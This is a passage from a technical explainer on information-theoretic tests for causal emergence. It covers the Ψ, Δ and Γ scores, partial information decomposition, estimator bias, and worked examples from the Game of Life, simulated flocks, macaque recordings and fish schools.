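In an electroencephalogram (EEG), for example, each electrode on the scalp records a mixture of electrical sources in the brain. Suppose there are two independent sources of equal strength, both with Gaussian (bell-curve) fluctuations, and the first has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one step later. One electrode records the sum of the sources and another records the difference. If V is the average of the two electrodes, it equals the first source. V has 1.20 bits of information about its own next value,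 and each electrode has 0.37 bits about that same value, so Ψ is 0.45 bits. With the sources themselves as the parts, Ψ is zero, so the mixing alone makes the first source look emergent.

How much detail the analyst keeps about each part also matters. Before calculating Ψ for the flock, Rosas and colleagues reduced each of the ten birds to its distance from the centre of the simulated space. Dropping detail cannot increase a part's information about the future, so it tends to shrink the sum that Ψ subtracts and can raise Ψ. The ten distances also do not determine the flock's centre of mass, so it does not strictly supervene on the parts when they are described this way. The flocking result would be more convincing if it also held with full positions and headings.

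Riedl and Rosas recommend justifying the choice of parts and repeating the analysis with at least one other set. For EEG, the obvious alternative is estimated brain sources.

### Choosing or learning the macro variable

The macro variable has to supervene on the recorded parts. Rosas and colleagues note that a series with no connection to the system gets a positive Ψ if it predicts its own future. Air temperature near a flock, for example, would easily get a positive Ψ because it changes slowly and no bird's state predicts it.

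Analysts usually choose the macro variable from theory, as with a flock's centre of mass. Without a theory, they can use the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the parts' readings that varies most. But this component may not be the macro variable whose past best predicts its future, and some macro variables, such as the parity of a set of bits, are not weighted sums of the parts' readings.

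A third option is to learn V from the data. In *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to compute a V with the highest possible Ψ. Other networks, called critics, estimated how much information V and each part had about V's next value. The first trial used six bits. At each step, the parity of the first five bits and the value of the sixth each had a 0.99 probability of staying the same. The network found the parity and came close to its true Ψ of 0.92 bits. When the researchers removed the parts from the training objective and scored V only on how well it predicted its own next value, the network instead learned the sixth bit, which is one of the parts but predicts itself as well as the parity does.

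In the Game of Life, the learned variable could be used to identify which of four shapes a glider had with 53% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, but it contained no information about the glider's position. This is a partial success at best, because the researchers had to train another network to find out what the variable meant.

Learning V creates a new way to get a false positive. The critics tend to underestimate information. An underestimate for V lowers Ψ, but an underestimate for a part raises it, so training can settle on a V that the parts' critics happen to handle badly. McSharry and colleagues therefore froze the finished network, retrained the critics and recalculated the score, using a version that corrects for double-counted redundancy. The result was positive for three kinds of brain recording:

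| Recording | Score during training | Corrected score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes on a macaque's brain | 0.8 ± 0.12 | 1.2 ± 0.19 |
| Magnetic sensors around people's heads (MEG) | 3.0 ± 0.30 | 2.6 ± 0.52 |
| Functional MRI scans of people | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 3.3 ± 0.44 |

The correction can only raise a score, yet the MEG figure fell. The margins of error overlap, but an inflated training score would produce a fall like this. McSharry and colleagues also found emergent variables more easily in MEG than with electrodes on the brain, and suggest spatial resolution as a possible reason. Mixing could also explain this, because each MEG sensor sits outside the head and picks up signals from many sources.

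The final score has to be calculated on data not used in training, because V may fit accidents of one recording, and retraining the critics does not protect against this. For their macaque data, Rosas and colleagues fitted the model of wrist position on 60% of the data and calculated Ψ on the other 40%. The two portions should be long, separate blocks of time, because assigning individual time steps at random would give almost every test sample a near-copy in the training data.

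The same precaution applies when someone tries several macro variables by hand and reports the best one. If a test gives false positives 5% of the time, about five out of a hundred useless candidates will pass.

Macro variables can also be learned using a target other than Ψ. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes NIS+, a method that searches for macro variables with high effective information, a measure that treats all present states as equally likely.

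### The time step

Slow variables are highly predictable over short time steps, which can produce a large Ψ even when the parts don't interact. Suppose V is the average of ten independent, slowly drifting parts, each with Gaussian fluctuations and a correlation of 0.99 between successive readings. V accounts for 98% of the variation in its own value one step later, which provides 2.83 bits of information. Each part accounts for about a tenth of that variation but provides only 0.07 bits, because information rises steeply as a prediction becomes nearly exact. Subtracting the ten parts' contributions from V's gives a Ψ of 2.08 bits. At 69 steps ahead, where the correlation has fallen to 0.5, Ψ is 0.02 bits.

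Long time steps can hide dynamics. A blinker in the Game of Life is a row of three live cells that switches between horizontal and vertical at every update. If we record only every second update, the blinker appears never to change. In a noisy system, if the step is long enough, the current state no longer helps predict the next recorded one.

Rosas and colleagues found a positive Ψ in the macaque data at time steps from 8 milliseconds to about 0.2 seconds. At longer steps, the predicted wrist position and the individual electrodes both had less information about the future, and the two amounts were nearly equal. Reporting Ψ over a range of time steps is more useful than reporting a single value because readers can check whether the effect occurs at the speed of an arm movement or only between almost identical readings. It also prevents the analyst from reporting only the most favourable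 step.

### Unrecorded variables and changing conditions

For a fixed V, recording another part can only lower Ψ or leave it unchanged, because Ψ subtracts a non-negative contribution for each part. A positive score from an incomplete recording might therefore disappear in a fuller one. If a flock follows a leader that the camera missed, the centre of mass may predict the flock's path better than the recorded birds do separately, although the leader alone would have predicted it just as well.

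Past observations can sometimes supply a missing variable. For example, two successive photographs of a bird can show its speed, which a single photograph does not. Rosas and colleagues suggest building on a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which shows that in suitable systems, several past values of a recorded variable can stand in for unrecorded variables. However, adding past values multiplies the number of possible states, which makes information harder to estimate.

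Estimates from one long recording also assume that the system is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout. Suppose two unrelated switches are each on 90% of the time in the first half of a recording and 10% of the time in the second. Within each half, the mutual information between them is zero. Over the whole recording, they match 82% of the time, and the estimated mutual information is 0.32 bits. A shared change, such as a flock settling down at dusk, can similarly raise the estimate for birds.

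Analysing shorter segments helps, but leaves fewer samples for each estimate. If the system can be restarted, a better solution is to compare many runs at the same moment. Rosas and colleagues did this for the Game of Life. They ran it 50,000 times from different starting boards and compared the objects at the start with those present 1,000 updates later, so it did not matter how much the board changed in between.

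A common treatment for drift is differencing, which replaces each reading with the change since the previous one. Differencing the ten drifting parts reduces Ψ from 2.08 bits to practically zero. But it can also remove a real effect if the macro variable changes slowly, and it creates patterns in pure noise. An unusually high reading produces a rise and then a fall, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. If the noise is Gaussian, each change appears to have 0.21 bits of information about the next.

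Filtering raises similar problems. Rosas and colleagues kept frequencies down to 0.1 Hz in the macaque recordings and used 120 readings per second. McSharry and colleagues took their macaque data from the same original study, but removed frequencies below 1 Hz and used 300 readings per second. Their macaque scores would therefore not be directly comparable even if they had used the same macro variable. An analyst should run the test with and without each optional step, and put artificial noise through the same processing to see what score it gets.

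### Estimating information

Mutual information is defined in terms of probabilities, which have to be estimated from the samples in a recording. For variables with a few possible values, such as the cells of a Life board, the simplest method is the plug-in estimator, which counts how often each combination of values occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Positions, voltages and other continuous readings need a different approach or an extra step.

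Binning sorts continuous readings into ranges and then counts them. It can detect any kind of relationship, provided the bins are fine enough to show it and contain enough samples. The Gaussian estimator assumes bell-curve fluctuations and needs only the correlation r between two variables:

I = −½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 − r<sup>2</sup>).

It works well with little data, but misses relationships that do not show up as correlation. For example, if X is symmetric around zero and Y is its square, r is zero even though X determines Y. Riedl and Rosas suggest transforming non-Gaussian readings first or using an estimator that does not assume a particular distribution.

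Nearest-neighbour estimators are the main alternative. For each sample, they find the distance to its few closest neighbours using both variables together, then count how many samples are within that distance on each variable separately. These counts are larger when the variables are less closely related, because more samples are then close on one variable but far apart on the other. Rosas and colleagues used an estimator of this type for the flock. They excluded neighbours within ten time steps, because consecutive readings are close together whether or not the variables are related.

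### How many samples are enough

The plug-in estimator is biased upward. Two fair coins rarely match on exactly half of a finite set of tosses, and any departure looks like information. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the error from the three entropies in

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

A sample usually looks less varied than its source, so each entropy comes out too low, by about (number of states − 1)/(2N) for N samples. The joint entropy has the most states and the largest error, and it has a minus sign. Writing |X| and |Y| for the number of values each variable can take, and dividing by ln 2 to convert to bits, the net bias is approximately

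(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2).

The table applies this to binary parts taken jointly and a binary target.

| Parts taken jointly | Joint states | Spurious bits with 10,000 samples | Samples needed for a bias of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00007 | 72 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.002 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.07 | 74,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 76 | 76 million |

A binary target has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the formula's figure of 76 spurious bits is impossible. The formula does not apply here, and the estimate is unusable. If the parts behave like independent coins, nearly every joint state in the recording will occur only once. The state then identifies the target's recorded value almost every time, so the estimator returns about 0.995 bits even if the target is an independent coin toss. Collecting enough data would take about a month at 30 readings per second.

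Ten parts are also too many if the target is their joint next state. With 10,000 samples, the formula gives 75 spurious bits, although the target has at most 10 bits of uncertainty.

This is why tests for large systems use pairs of variables. With twenty binary parts and a binary V, Ψ requires twenty-one estimates, each with a bias of about 0.00007 bits. Mediano and colleagues cite this as a main practical advantage of pairwise measures. Any criterion that uses the complete state of the parts needs either far more data or strong assumptions about how the parts are related.

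The bias can be large even for pairs of variables. With 10,000 samples, it is 0.006 bits for ten bins per variable and 0.71 bits for a hundred. Using different numbers of bins for V and the parts can also distort Ψ. If V has a hundred bins and each of ten parts has two, the bias adds 0.71 bits to V's term but only 0.07 to the sum of the parts' terms, so Ψ comes out 0.64 bits too high. Coarse bins may also discard some of the parts' real information, which raises Ψ further.

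The formula assumes independent samples, but successive readings are usually similar. If two series each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive readings, 10,000 readings of each give about as precise an estimate of the correlation between the series as 1,050 independent readings would. The bias is then nearly ten times as large as the value calculated from the formula.

Subtracting the expected bias is the simplest correction, but it needs adequate data. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) requires at least as many samples as there are possible states. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) is stricter and requires every possible state to occur many times. The correction also depends on the number of possible states, which is often unknown. A tightly coordinated flock may never visit most of the states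 that the formula counts, so the formula would subtract too much. Counting only the states that appear in the recording misses rare ones, so the formula would subtract too little.

Another approach is to shuffle one of the variables, which destroys the relationship but leaves the bias. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* did this 100 times for each neuron and averaged the results to estimate the bias. A third option is a Bayesian estimator, which combines the counts with prior assumptions about the probabilities. Rosas and colleagues used one for the Game of Life.

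Bias corrections can also be inaccurate. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* compared several of them on simulated neurons whose true information was known. Uncorrected estimates were too high by an average of 0.26 bits per spike. One existing correction made them 0.21 too low, and another left them 0.18 too high. Two new methods came within 0.05 on average. An analyst should therefore recalculate the score on half the data and then on a quarter. If the score rises as the data shrink, bias is probably still contributing to it.

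### Choosing a partial information decomposition

Ψ can be computed without defining redundancy. Analysts who want the redundant, unique and synergistic portions themselves have to choose a partial information decomposition (PID), and the number of portions soon becomes unmanageable as sources are added. With three sources, one portion is the information available both from the first source and from the other two together. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, give the general count as a Dedekind number minus two, which grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources. Ordinary mutual information supplies only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 equations for n sources, too few to determine all the portions.

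| Sources | Portions to find | Equations available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit at five sources. The decomposition has more portions than equations to determine them. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 ways to resolve this and find no consensus on which is best.

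More research will not produce a definition with every desirable property, because some of the properties contradict each other. Matthias and colleagues prove this for three that seem hard to give up:

- No portion is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Each portion obeys a chain rule, so that redundancy about a pair of targets equals redundancy about the first plus redundancy about the second once the first is known.

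Ordinary mutual information has all three properties, but no PID can have them all. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) similarly proves that, with three or more sources, no PID can both avoid negative portions and satisfy a chain rule for sources that are already known.

These disputes affect tests of emergence. Suppose two independent fair bits never interact and always keep their values. Together they give 2 bits of information about their joint next state, and each alone gives 1 bit. Many people would call each bit's information unique and say there is no synergy. But a popular definition, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' information. This gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the sources are independent. The equations then require 1 bit of synergy, so a test for synergy would find it in two isolated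 parts.

Ψ gives the same result for a suitable V. If V records whether the two bits differ, Ψ is 1 bit, because V persists and neither bit alone predicts it. McSharry and colleagues found a noisier case when they trained a second network on their six bits. The network learned an unplanned variable that records whether the parity and the sixth bit differ. They counted this variable as emergent although the parity and the sixth bit evolve independently.

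Rosas and colleagues present Ψ as valid for any PID that meets certain requirements, including that computing a new variable from the target cannot increase synergy. The present bits have 1 bit of purely synergistic information about whether the next bits differ, so under this requirement they must have at least 1 bit of synergistic information about the next bits themselves. A PID that finds no synergy between isolated bits breaks this requirement. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a definition of synergy chosen to fit the view that emergence requires interaction.

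The amount of synergy also depends on the definition in the earlier example, where Y is 1 only if two fair coins are both 1. Minimum mutual information gives 0.50 bits. A definition that Riedl and Rosas work through gives 0.31 bits, because it counts only what someone could reveal about Y without revealing anything about either coin separately. They recommend naming the definition and repeating the analysis with one from a different family.

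For larger systems, researchers often decompose the information for every pair of parts and take the median or another summary. This keeps the number of portions at four but cannot detect synergy that needs three or more parts. In the parity system with three or more bits, no pair has any information about the next row, so every pairwise synergy is zero even though Ψ is 0.53 bits.

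## Testing whether the whole predicts more than its parts

The whole-minus-sum score Ψ is a practical test for emergence as defined in a theory that Rosas and colleagues built on partial information decomposition. A macro variable can meet the definition and still fail the test, so a positive Ψ is much more informative than a negative one.

### Emergence as unique information

Let X<sub>t</sub> be the present state of all n parts, X<sub>t′</sub> their state at a later time t′, and V a macro variable that supervenes on them. Rosas and colleagues call V emergent if

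Un(V<sub>t</sub>; X<sub>t′</sub> | X<sub>t</sub>) > 0,

where Un is the unique information that V has about the later state, meaning information that no single part has on its own. In the parity system, all 0.53 bits of the parity's information about the next row are unique.

V therefore cannot be emergent if one part determines it. For example, if every bird in a flock copies a leader's heading exactly, the leader's heading determines the average heading, so the average is not emergent.

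A stricter version compares V with groups of parts. V is emergent of order k if it gives information about the later state that no group of k or fewer parts gives. In a parity system of five bits, any four bits together give no information about the parity, so the parity is emergent of order 4. A variable that records whether two particular bits differ can be emergent of order 1 at most, because those two bits determine it. Mediano and colleagues suggest using the largest k at which V is still emergent to measure how many parts the effect involves. This takes much more data because the analyst has to estimate information for whole groups.

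No V can be emergent of order n, because a group of n parts is the complete state. The theory's answer to the supervenience paradox therefore applies only below order n, where V is compared with incomplete groups of parts.

### Which systems can have an emergent variable

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent variable of order k if and only if

Syn<sup>(k)</sup>(X<sub>t</sub>; X<sub>t′</sub>) > 0.

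The left-hand side is the information about the later state that the parts have together but that no group of k or fewer parts has. It is called the system's emergence capacity because no V can have more unique information than this.

The proof by Rosas and colleagues takes V to be the complete state X<sub>t</sub>. X<sub>t</sub> trivially supervenes on the parts, and its unique information equals the synergy, so any system with synergy has at least one emergent variable. Conversely, a variable computed from X<sub>t</sub> cannot have more unique information than X<sub>t</sub>, so a system without synergy has no emergent variables. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the complete state is a poor choice of V in practice, and that researchers usually want a variable with a shorter description.

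The theorem is useful when nobody has a candidate for V, because an analyst can measure synergy without one. Mediano and colleagues review studies that measured synergy in functional MRI scans of people. Sensory and motor brain regions shared mostly redundant information, while the association regions, which combine information from several senses, were more synergistic. These studies analysed regions in pairs because there was no efficient way to estimate the relevant synergy for three or more. They also did not identify a particular emergent variable.

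Positive capacity is an easy condition to meet. If one part switches on only when two others are both on, and those two behave like fair coins, the synergy is at least 0.19 bits. Each cell in the Game of Life depends on nine cells at once, and most systems with interacting parts combine inputs in a similar way. The theorem therefore rules out few systems that anyone would want to test. The interesting questions are how large the synergy is and which V carries it.

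The "if and only if" also depends on the decomposition. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, discuss an example in which the three sources are two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three together. The sources have 2 bits of information about the target. But if a decomposition follows the standard rules for redundancy and treats two independent bits as having no redundant information about the pair they form, it yields three portions of 1 bit each, which add up to more than the total. Lyu and colleagues argue that better rules cannot solve the general problem, because two systems can have identical portions and different totals.

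Minimum mutual information avoids the contradiction and meets the requirements that Rosas and colleagues set, so the theorem holds for at least one decomposition. It is also the definition under which there is synergy between isolated bits.

### Downward causation and causal decoupling

Rosas and colleagues divide emergence into two kinds according to what V predicts. In downward causation, V has unique information about the later state of an individual part. In causal decoupling, the current and later states of V share information that no individual part has at either time.

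Integrated information decomposition extends PID by also classifying information by how the later parts carry it, which makes it possible to separate causal decoupling from downward causation. With two parts, there are four kinds of information at the present time and four at the later time, which gives sixteen combinations. Information that is synergistic at both times counts as causal decoupling. The other three combinations that start as synergy count as downward causation. Emergence capacity is the sum of causal decoupling and downward causation.

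The parity system is a case of pure decoupling, because the parity of one row predicts the parity of the next row but none of its individual bits. For downward causation, Rosas and colleagues use a row whose parity sets the first bit of the next row, while coin flips set the other bits. The present row completely determines that first bit, although no single bit in the present row gives any information about it.

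The term "downward causation" overstates what happens here. An engineer could build the second system by connecting every bit to a chain of exclusive-or gates that sets the first bit. The first bit then follows an ordinary micro rule with several inputs, and that rule covers everything that happens. Philosophers usually mean something stronger by the term, such as Chalmers's case in which the ordinary laws fail when the parts are in certain configurations.

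Rosas and colleagues say that their theory is unrelated to Chalmers's strong emergence because the theory concerns prediction, not explanation. The parity system is not strongly emergent, because anyone who knows its rule can deduce everything about its parity. It is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either, because the probabilities for its parity can be calculated without simulating the row. If the parity persists with probability 0.9 at each step, the probability that it is the same after t steps as at the start is (1 + 0.8<sup>t</sup>)/2.

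A system can also be weakly emergent and still score zero on a test based on information. If Bedau is right, the end of the R pentomino's growth is weakly emergent. But the R pentomino is a single starting pattern under a deterministic rule, so every later state is certain and every mutual information is zero. A test based on information needs a system that varies, either during a recording or between runs.

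### The formulas for Ψ, Δ and Γ

Measuring unique information directly requires a choice of PID and, for more than a few parts, an impractical amount of data. Rosas and colleagues therefore derive three scores that use only ordinary mutual information. For order 1 they are

Ψ = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t′</sub>) − Σ<sub>j</sub> I(X<sub>t</sub><sup>j</sup>; V<sub>t′</sub>)

Δ = max<sub>j</sub> [ I(V<sub>t</sub>; X<sub>t′</sub><sup>j</sup>) − Σ<sub>i</sub> I(X<sub>t</sub><sup>i</sup>; X<sub>t′</sub><sup>j</sup>) ]

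Γ = max<sub>j</sub> I(V<sub>t</sub>; X<sub>t′</sub><sup>j</sup>),

where X<sub>t</sub><sup>j</sup> is the state of part j at time t.

Ψ compares how well V and the separate parts predict V's future. Δ makes the same comparison for the future of each individual part and takes the largest result. Γ is the largest mutual information between V and the future of any individual part. With 64 parts, Ψ requires 65 estimates of mutual information and Γ requires 64. Δ requires 4,160 because it also needs an estimate between each part and the future of every part.

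| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Ψ > 0 | V is emergent |
| Δ > 0 | V shows downward causation |
| Ψ > 0 and Γ = 0 | V shows causal decoupling |
| Ψ ≤ 0 | Nothing about whether V is emergent |
| Δ ≤ 0 | Nothing about whether V shows downward causation |

A positive Ψ is sufficient because the separate parts cannot supply more information than the sum of what each supplies. If V has more than that sum, some of its information must be missing from every single part. The formal proof shows that Ψ can never exceed the system's synergy. It has three steps:

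- V is computed from the parts, so it cannot predict its own future better than the complete state does. Replacing V<sub>t</sub> with X<sub>t</sub> in the first term of Ψ therefore cannot lower the result.
- The complete state's information about V<sub>t′</sub>, minus the sum for the separate parts, cannot exceed the synergy about V<sub>t′</sub>.
- V<sub>t′</sub> is computed from the later parts, so the synergy about V<sub>t′</sub> cannot exceed the synergy about X<sub>t′</sub>.

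The last two steps are among the properties the chosen PID must satisfy. Because Ψ is only a lower bound, a system with a higher Ψ does not necessarily have more synergy.

For order k, the analyst subtracts the information provided by every group of k parts instead of by each part alone. Ten parts form 45 pairs, so the sum quickly becomes large and a positive score is harder to get.

All three scores need the joint distribution of present and later states, which unordered snapshots do not provide. Rosas and colleagues warn that this makes the theory hard to apply to systems in thermal equilibrium. For example, two standard ways of simulating a magnet can behave differently even in equilibrium, so they could receive different scores.

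### Worked examples: parity and copied bits

The table gives the scores for four systems of bits, one step ahead. The figures are for many runs from random starting states.

| System | V | Ψ | Δ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A row whose parity persists with probability 0.9 | Parity | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| A row whose parity sets the next first bit; coin flips set the rest | Parity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten identical bits that copy themselves | Their common value | −9 | −9 | 1 |
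| Three bits whose parity persists with probability 0.9, and ten identical bits that copy themselves | Parity and common value | −8.47 | 0 | 1 |

The parity system passes the test for causal decoupling, because Ψ is 0.53 − 0 and Γ is zero.

In the second system, the parity determines one later bit, so Δ is 1. But the next parity also depends on fresh coin flips, so the present parity does not predict it and Ψ is zero. The parity is emergent by the definition, and an analyst who calculated only Ψ would miss it.

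The ten identical bits show how strongly Ψ penalises redundancy. Their common value has 1 bit of information about its own future, but so does each of the ten copies, which gives Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. In this case V really is not emergent, because any one bit determines it. (In a single recording these bits would never change, so every term would be zero.)

The fourth system combines the first and third. V has 0.53 + 1 = 1.53 bits of information about its own future, and the copied bits again contribute 10 to the sum, so Ψ is −8.47. V is emergent here because it includes a parity that no single bit predicts. The third and fourth systems have similar negative scores, although V is emergent only in the fourth.

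The same rule can also score differently depending on how the system was behaving when someone recorded it. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, each row's parity sets the first bit of the next row and also tends to persist. If the parity persists with probability 0.9 and every run starts from a random row, Ψ is 0.53 and Δ is 1. But in a long recording, the first bit always equals the previous row's parity, so it matches the present parity nine times in ten and provides 0.32 bits of information about the next row's parity. Ψ falls to 0.21 and Δ to 0.47.

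### The Game of Life

Rosas and colleagues tested the theory on collisions in the Game of Life. On each run, they placed up to two objects facing each other on the 15-by-15 board, in varied positions. Each was randomly chosen to be a glider, a lightweight spaceship (a larger moving pattern) or absent. After 1,000 updates, a program matched what was left against five categories: still shapes, blinking shapes, gliders, lightweight spaceships and an empty board. About 2% of runs ended with something that matched none of these.

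V was the set of object types on the board. The mutual information between its present and final values was 0.99 ± 0.02, and Ψ was 0.58 ± 0.02, so the 225 cells contributed 0.41 between them, or about 0.002 each. This agrees with the common view that gliders and their relatives are emergent, because the types of two colliding objects predict the outcome better than the separate cells do.

The result depends partly on where the experiment places the objects. A single cell gives little information about which objects are present because the objects could be almost anywhere. If each type always started in the same place, some cells would be live only when a spaceship was present. Each of those cells would identify the spaceship, so Ψ would subtract the same information many times. The score would then be very different, even if the rules of the game and the outcomes of the collisions were the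 same.

Γ was 0.009 ± 0.0002, about a hundredth of V's information about itself. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the objects may be causally decoupled from the cells. But the criterion requires Γ to be exactly zero, and 0.009 is many times its margin of error. Γ is also a maximum over single cells, so V could have a little information about each of many cells and Γ would still be low. A safer conclusion is that V has almost no information about any particular cell.

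### Simulated flocks

For the flocking model, Rosas and colleagues simulated ten birds in a square space 200 units wide whose opposite edges join, and used the flock's centre of mass as V. They varied how strongly each bird avoids its nearest neighbour, and kept fixed how strongly it flies towards the centre of the flock and aligns with its neighbours. They averaged Ψ over 25 runs of 5,000 steps for each setting.

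Ψ was positive only at intermediate levels of avoidance, where flocks form and break up and the centre of mass follows a smooth path. With strong avoidance, the birds scatter and the centre of mass predicts its own movement poorly. With no avoidance, the birds circle a slowly moving centre that predicts its own movement well, but their separate contributions to the prediction add up to more than the centre's.

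An analyst should therefore report both terms of Ψ as well as their difference. A low first term means that V provides little information about its own future. A high first term with a higher sum means that redundancy may be hiding an effect, as in the system that combines parity with copied bits. Rosas and colleagues say that the negative score for circling birds does not rule out emergence.

### Recordings from a macaque's brain

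In the third test, Rosas and colleagues used the recordings of the macaque reaching for objects to find out whether information about the movement is emergent relative to the separate electrodes.

The wrist's position itself could not serve as V because it does not supervene on the electrode readings. Like the air temperature near a flock, it could also have had a positive Ψ simply because it changes slowly.

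V was instead the statistical model's prediction of that position. The model reduced the 64 signals to 20 weighted sums chosen for their relation to the wrist, and used these to predict each of the three coordinates. At a time step of 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 ± 0.002 on data not used to fit the model. Γ was 0.049 ± 0.002, so V carried little information about the future of any single electrode's signal.

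A high Ψ could still come from the method, because the electrode signals change gradually and the model that combines them might produce a smooth V from any target. To check this, Rosas and colleagues shuffled the wrist positions in time, refitted the model and recalculated Ψ. The new V went through the same filtering and fitting but had no meaningful relation to the movement, and its Ψ was significantly lower. The evidence for emergence is therefore the difference between the two Ψ values, which is a stricter comparison than 1.275 against zero.

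### Adding back double-counted redundancy

Researchers have since used Ψ on gene networks, human brains and machine-learning systems, and begun to use it on groups of language-model agents. Many of these systems have a lot of redundancy, which makes false negatives likely. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) propose a correction in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*.

Suppose three parts all carry the same bit of information about V's future. Ψ subtracts this bit three times, although once would be enough, so the analyst should add it back twice. In general, the first-order correction is

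Ψ<sub>1</sub> = Ψ + (n − 1)R,

where R is the information about V<sub>t′</sub> that all n parts share. For the ten identical bits, R is 1 and the score rises from −9 to −9 + 9 = 0. This is the right answer, since V is not emergent.

Unlike Ψ itself, the correction requires a choice of PID. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information, which sets R equal to the information from the least informative part, so one uninformative part cancels the first-order correction. In the system that combines three parity bits with ten copied bits, no single parity bit carries information about V's future, so R is zero and the score stays at −8.47.

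Higher-order corrections deal with this by also adding back what smaller groups of parts share. The second-order correction covers groups of n − 1 parts, the third covers groups of n − 2, and so on. Each has to allow for what the larger groups have already contributed. With minimum mutual information, the complete series simplifies to

Ψ<sub>full</sub> = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t′</sub>) − max<sub>j</sub> I(X<sub>t</sub><sup>j</sup>; V<sub>t′</sub>),

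which is V's information about its own future minus that of the best single part. For the combined system this is 1.53 − 1 = 0.53, exactly the contribution of the parity. An analyst who uses minimum mutual information can calculate this difference directly and skip the series.

### Flocks and fish after the correction

Sas and colleagues repeated the flock simulations at three levels of avoidance, with 20 runs at each level. They also analysed six recordings of schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a shallow tank. A camera had filmed the fish from above at 20 frames per second, and V was again the centre of mass. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

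| Group of ten | Ψ | Ψ after the first-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds with no avoidance (rigid circling) | −1.39 (1.653) | 0.66 (0.208) |
| Birds with intermediate avoidance | 0.63 (0.078) | 0.777 (0.082) |
| Birds with high avoidance (nearly random movement) | 0.335 (0.046) | Almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 (0.14) | 0.98 (0.19) |

The correction changes the result for the rigid flock and the fish from inconclusive to emergent. It has the largest effect where the animals move most alike, as expected if double-counted redundancy was the problem.

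The score for the nearly random flock is harder to interpret. Sas and colleagues describe its movement as almost random and expected little synergy, but even the uncorrected Ψ is about seven standard deviations above zero, so a positive score did not distinguish flocking from nearly random movement. In the 2020 experiment, Ψ was not positive at high avoidance. Sas and colleagues say that they used the same parameters and random seeds, but the two papers describe different data preparation. In 2020, each bird's state was its distance from the centre of the simulated space. In the later simulations, it was the distance from the flock's centre of mass. This change could reduce the sum that Ψ subtracts, because a bird's distance from the centre of mass gives little information about where that centre is.

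The complete correction also makes the rigid flock the most emergent, ahead of the intermediate one, and the score falls steadily as avoidance increases. The 2020 finding that emergence peaks between order and disorder therefore depends on counting shared information more than once. Sas and colleagues suggest that redundancy drives the emergence in the rigid flock, and call for testing a finer range of settings before drawing a firm conclusion. The reversal may also depend on small quantities, since the rigid flock was only 0.12 behind after the first correction and the researchers describe the redundancy beyond the first order as negligible.

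The formula for the complete correction suggests a simpler explanation, that averages are less noisy than their components. For example, ten thermometers measure the temperature of one room, each with its own random error as variable as the temperature. The temperature has a correlation of 0.95 with its value one step later, all fluctuations are Gaussian, and V is the average reading. V carries 0.99 bits of information about its own next value, and each thermometer carries 0.38 bits about V's next value, so Ψ is −2.82. Both the first-order and the complete correction raise it to 0.61.

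The corrected score is close to the rigid flock's, although no thermometer affects any other. This result fits the theory's definition, because the average predicts something that no single thermometer predicts. But many people would hesitate to call the average reading emergent. Uncoupled parts can also pass the test without any correction. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found emergence in non-interacting random walkers, and suggest calling such systems "statistically autonomous" instead.

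The same doubt applies to the fish. Sas and colleagues expected a positive score because the fish visibly move together, and they treat the corrected result as a success for the method. That is a reasonable way to check an estimator, but it means the recordings are not independent evidence that schools of fish are emergent. A corrected score of 0.98 could come from fish that respond to each other, or from fish that respond separately to the same surroundings, with the average smoothing out their individual movements.

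Sas and colleagues also calculated Δ for the fish, which was −1.28 before the correction and −1.10 after it. They interpret these negative values as a sign that the school has no downward causation. But a negative Δ is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ, so the school's centre of mass may or may not provide unique information about where an individual fish will go next.

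## Testing whether a macro variable predicts itself without the parts

The score Ψ compares a macro variable with its parts taken separately. Another idea of emergence is that the whole follows its own laws, so forecasting it doesn't require information about the parts. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, give the example of a galaxy. If nothing outside disturbs it, someone can forecast its average position and total momentum from their current values, without knowing where any star is.

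### Granger emergence

An early attempt to measure this kind of self-sufficiency was Anil Seth's *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). Seth calls a macro variable emergent if it is both autonomous from the parts and dependent on them. Each condition asks whether extra information improves a forecast of V's next value:

- V is autonomous if its own past improves a forecast that already uses the parts' past.
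- V is dependent if the parts' past improves a forecast that already uses V's own past.

Seth tried the measure on a simulated flock. The macro variable was the centre of mass, according to *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011).

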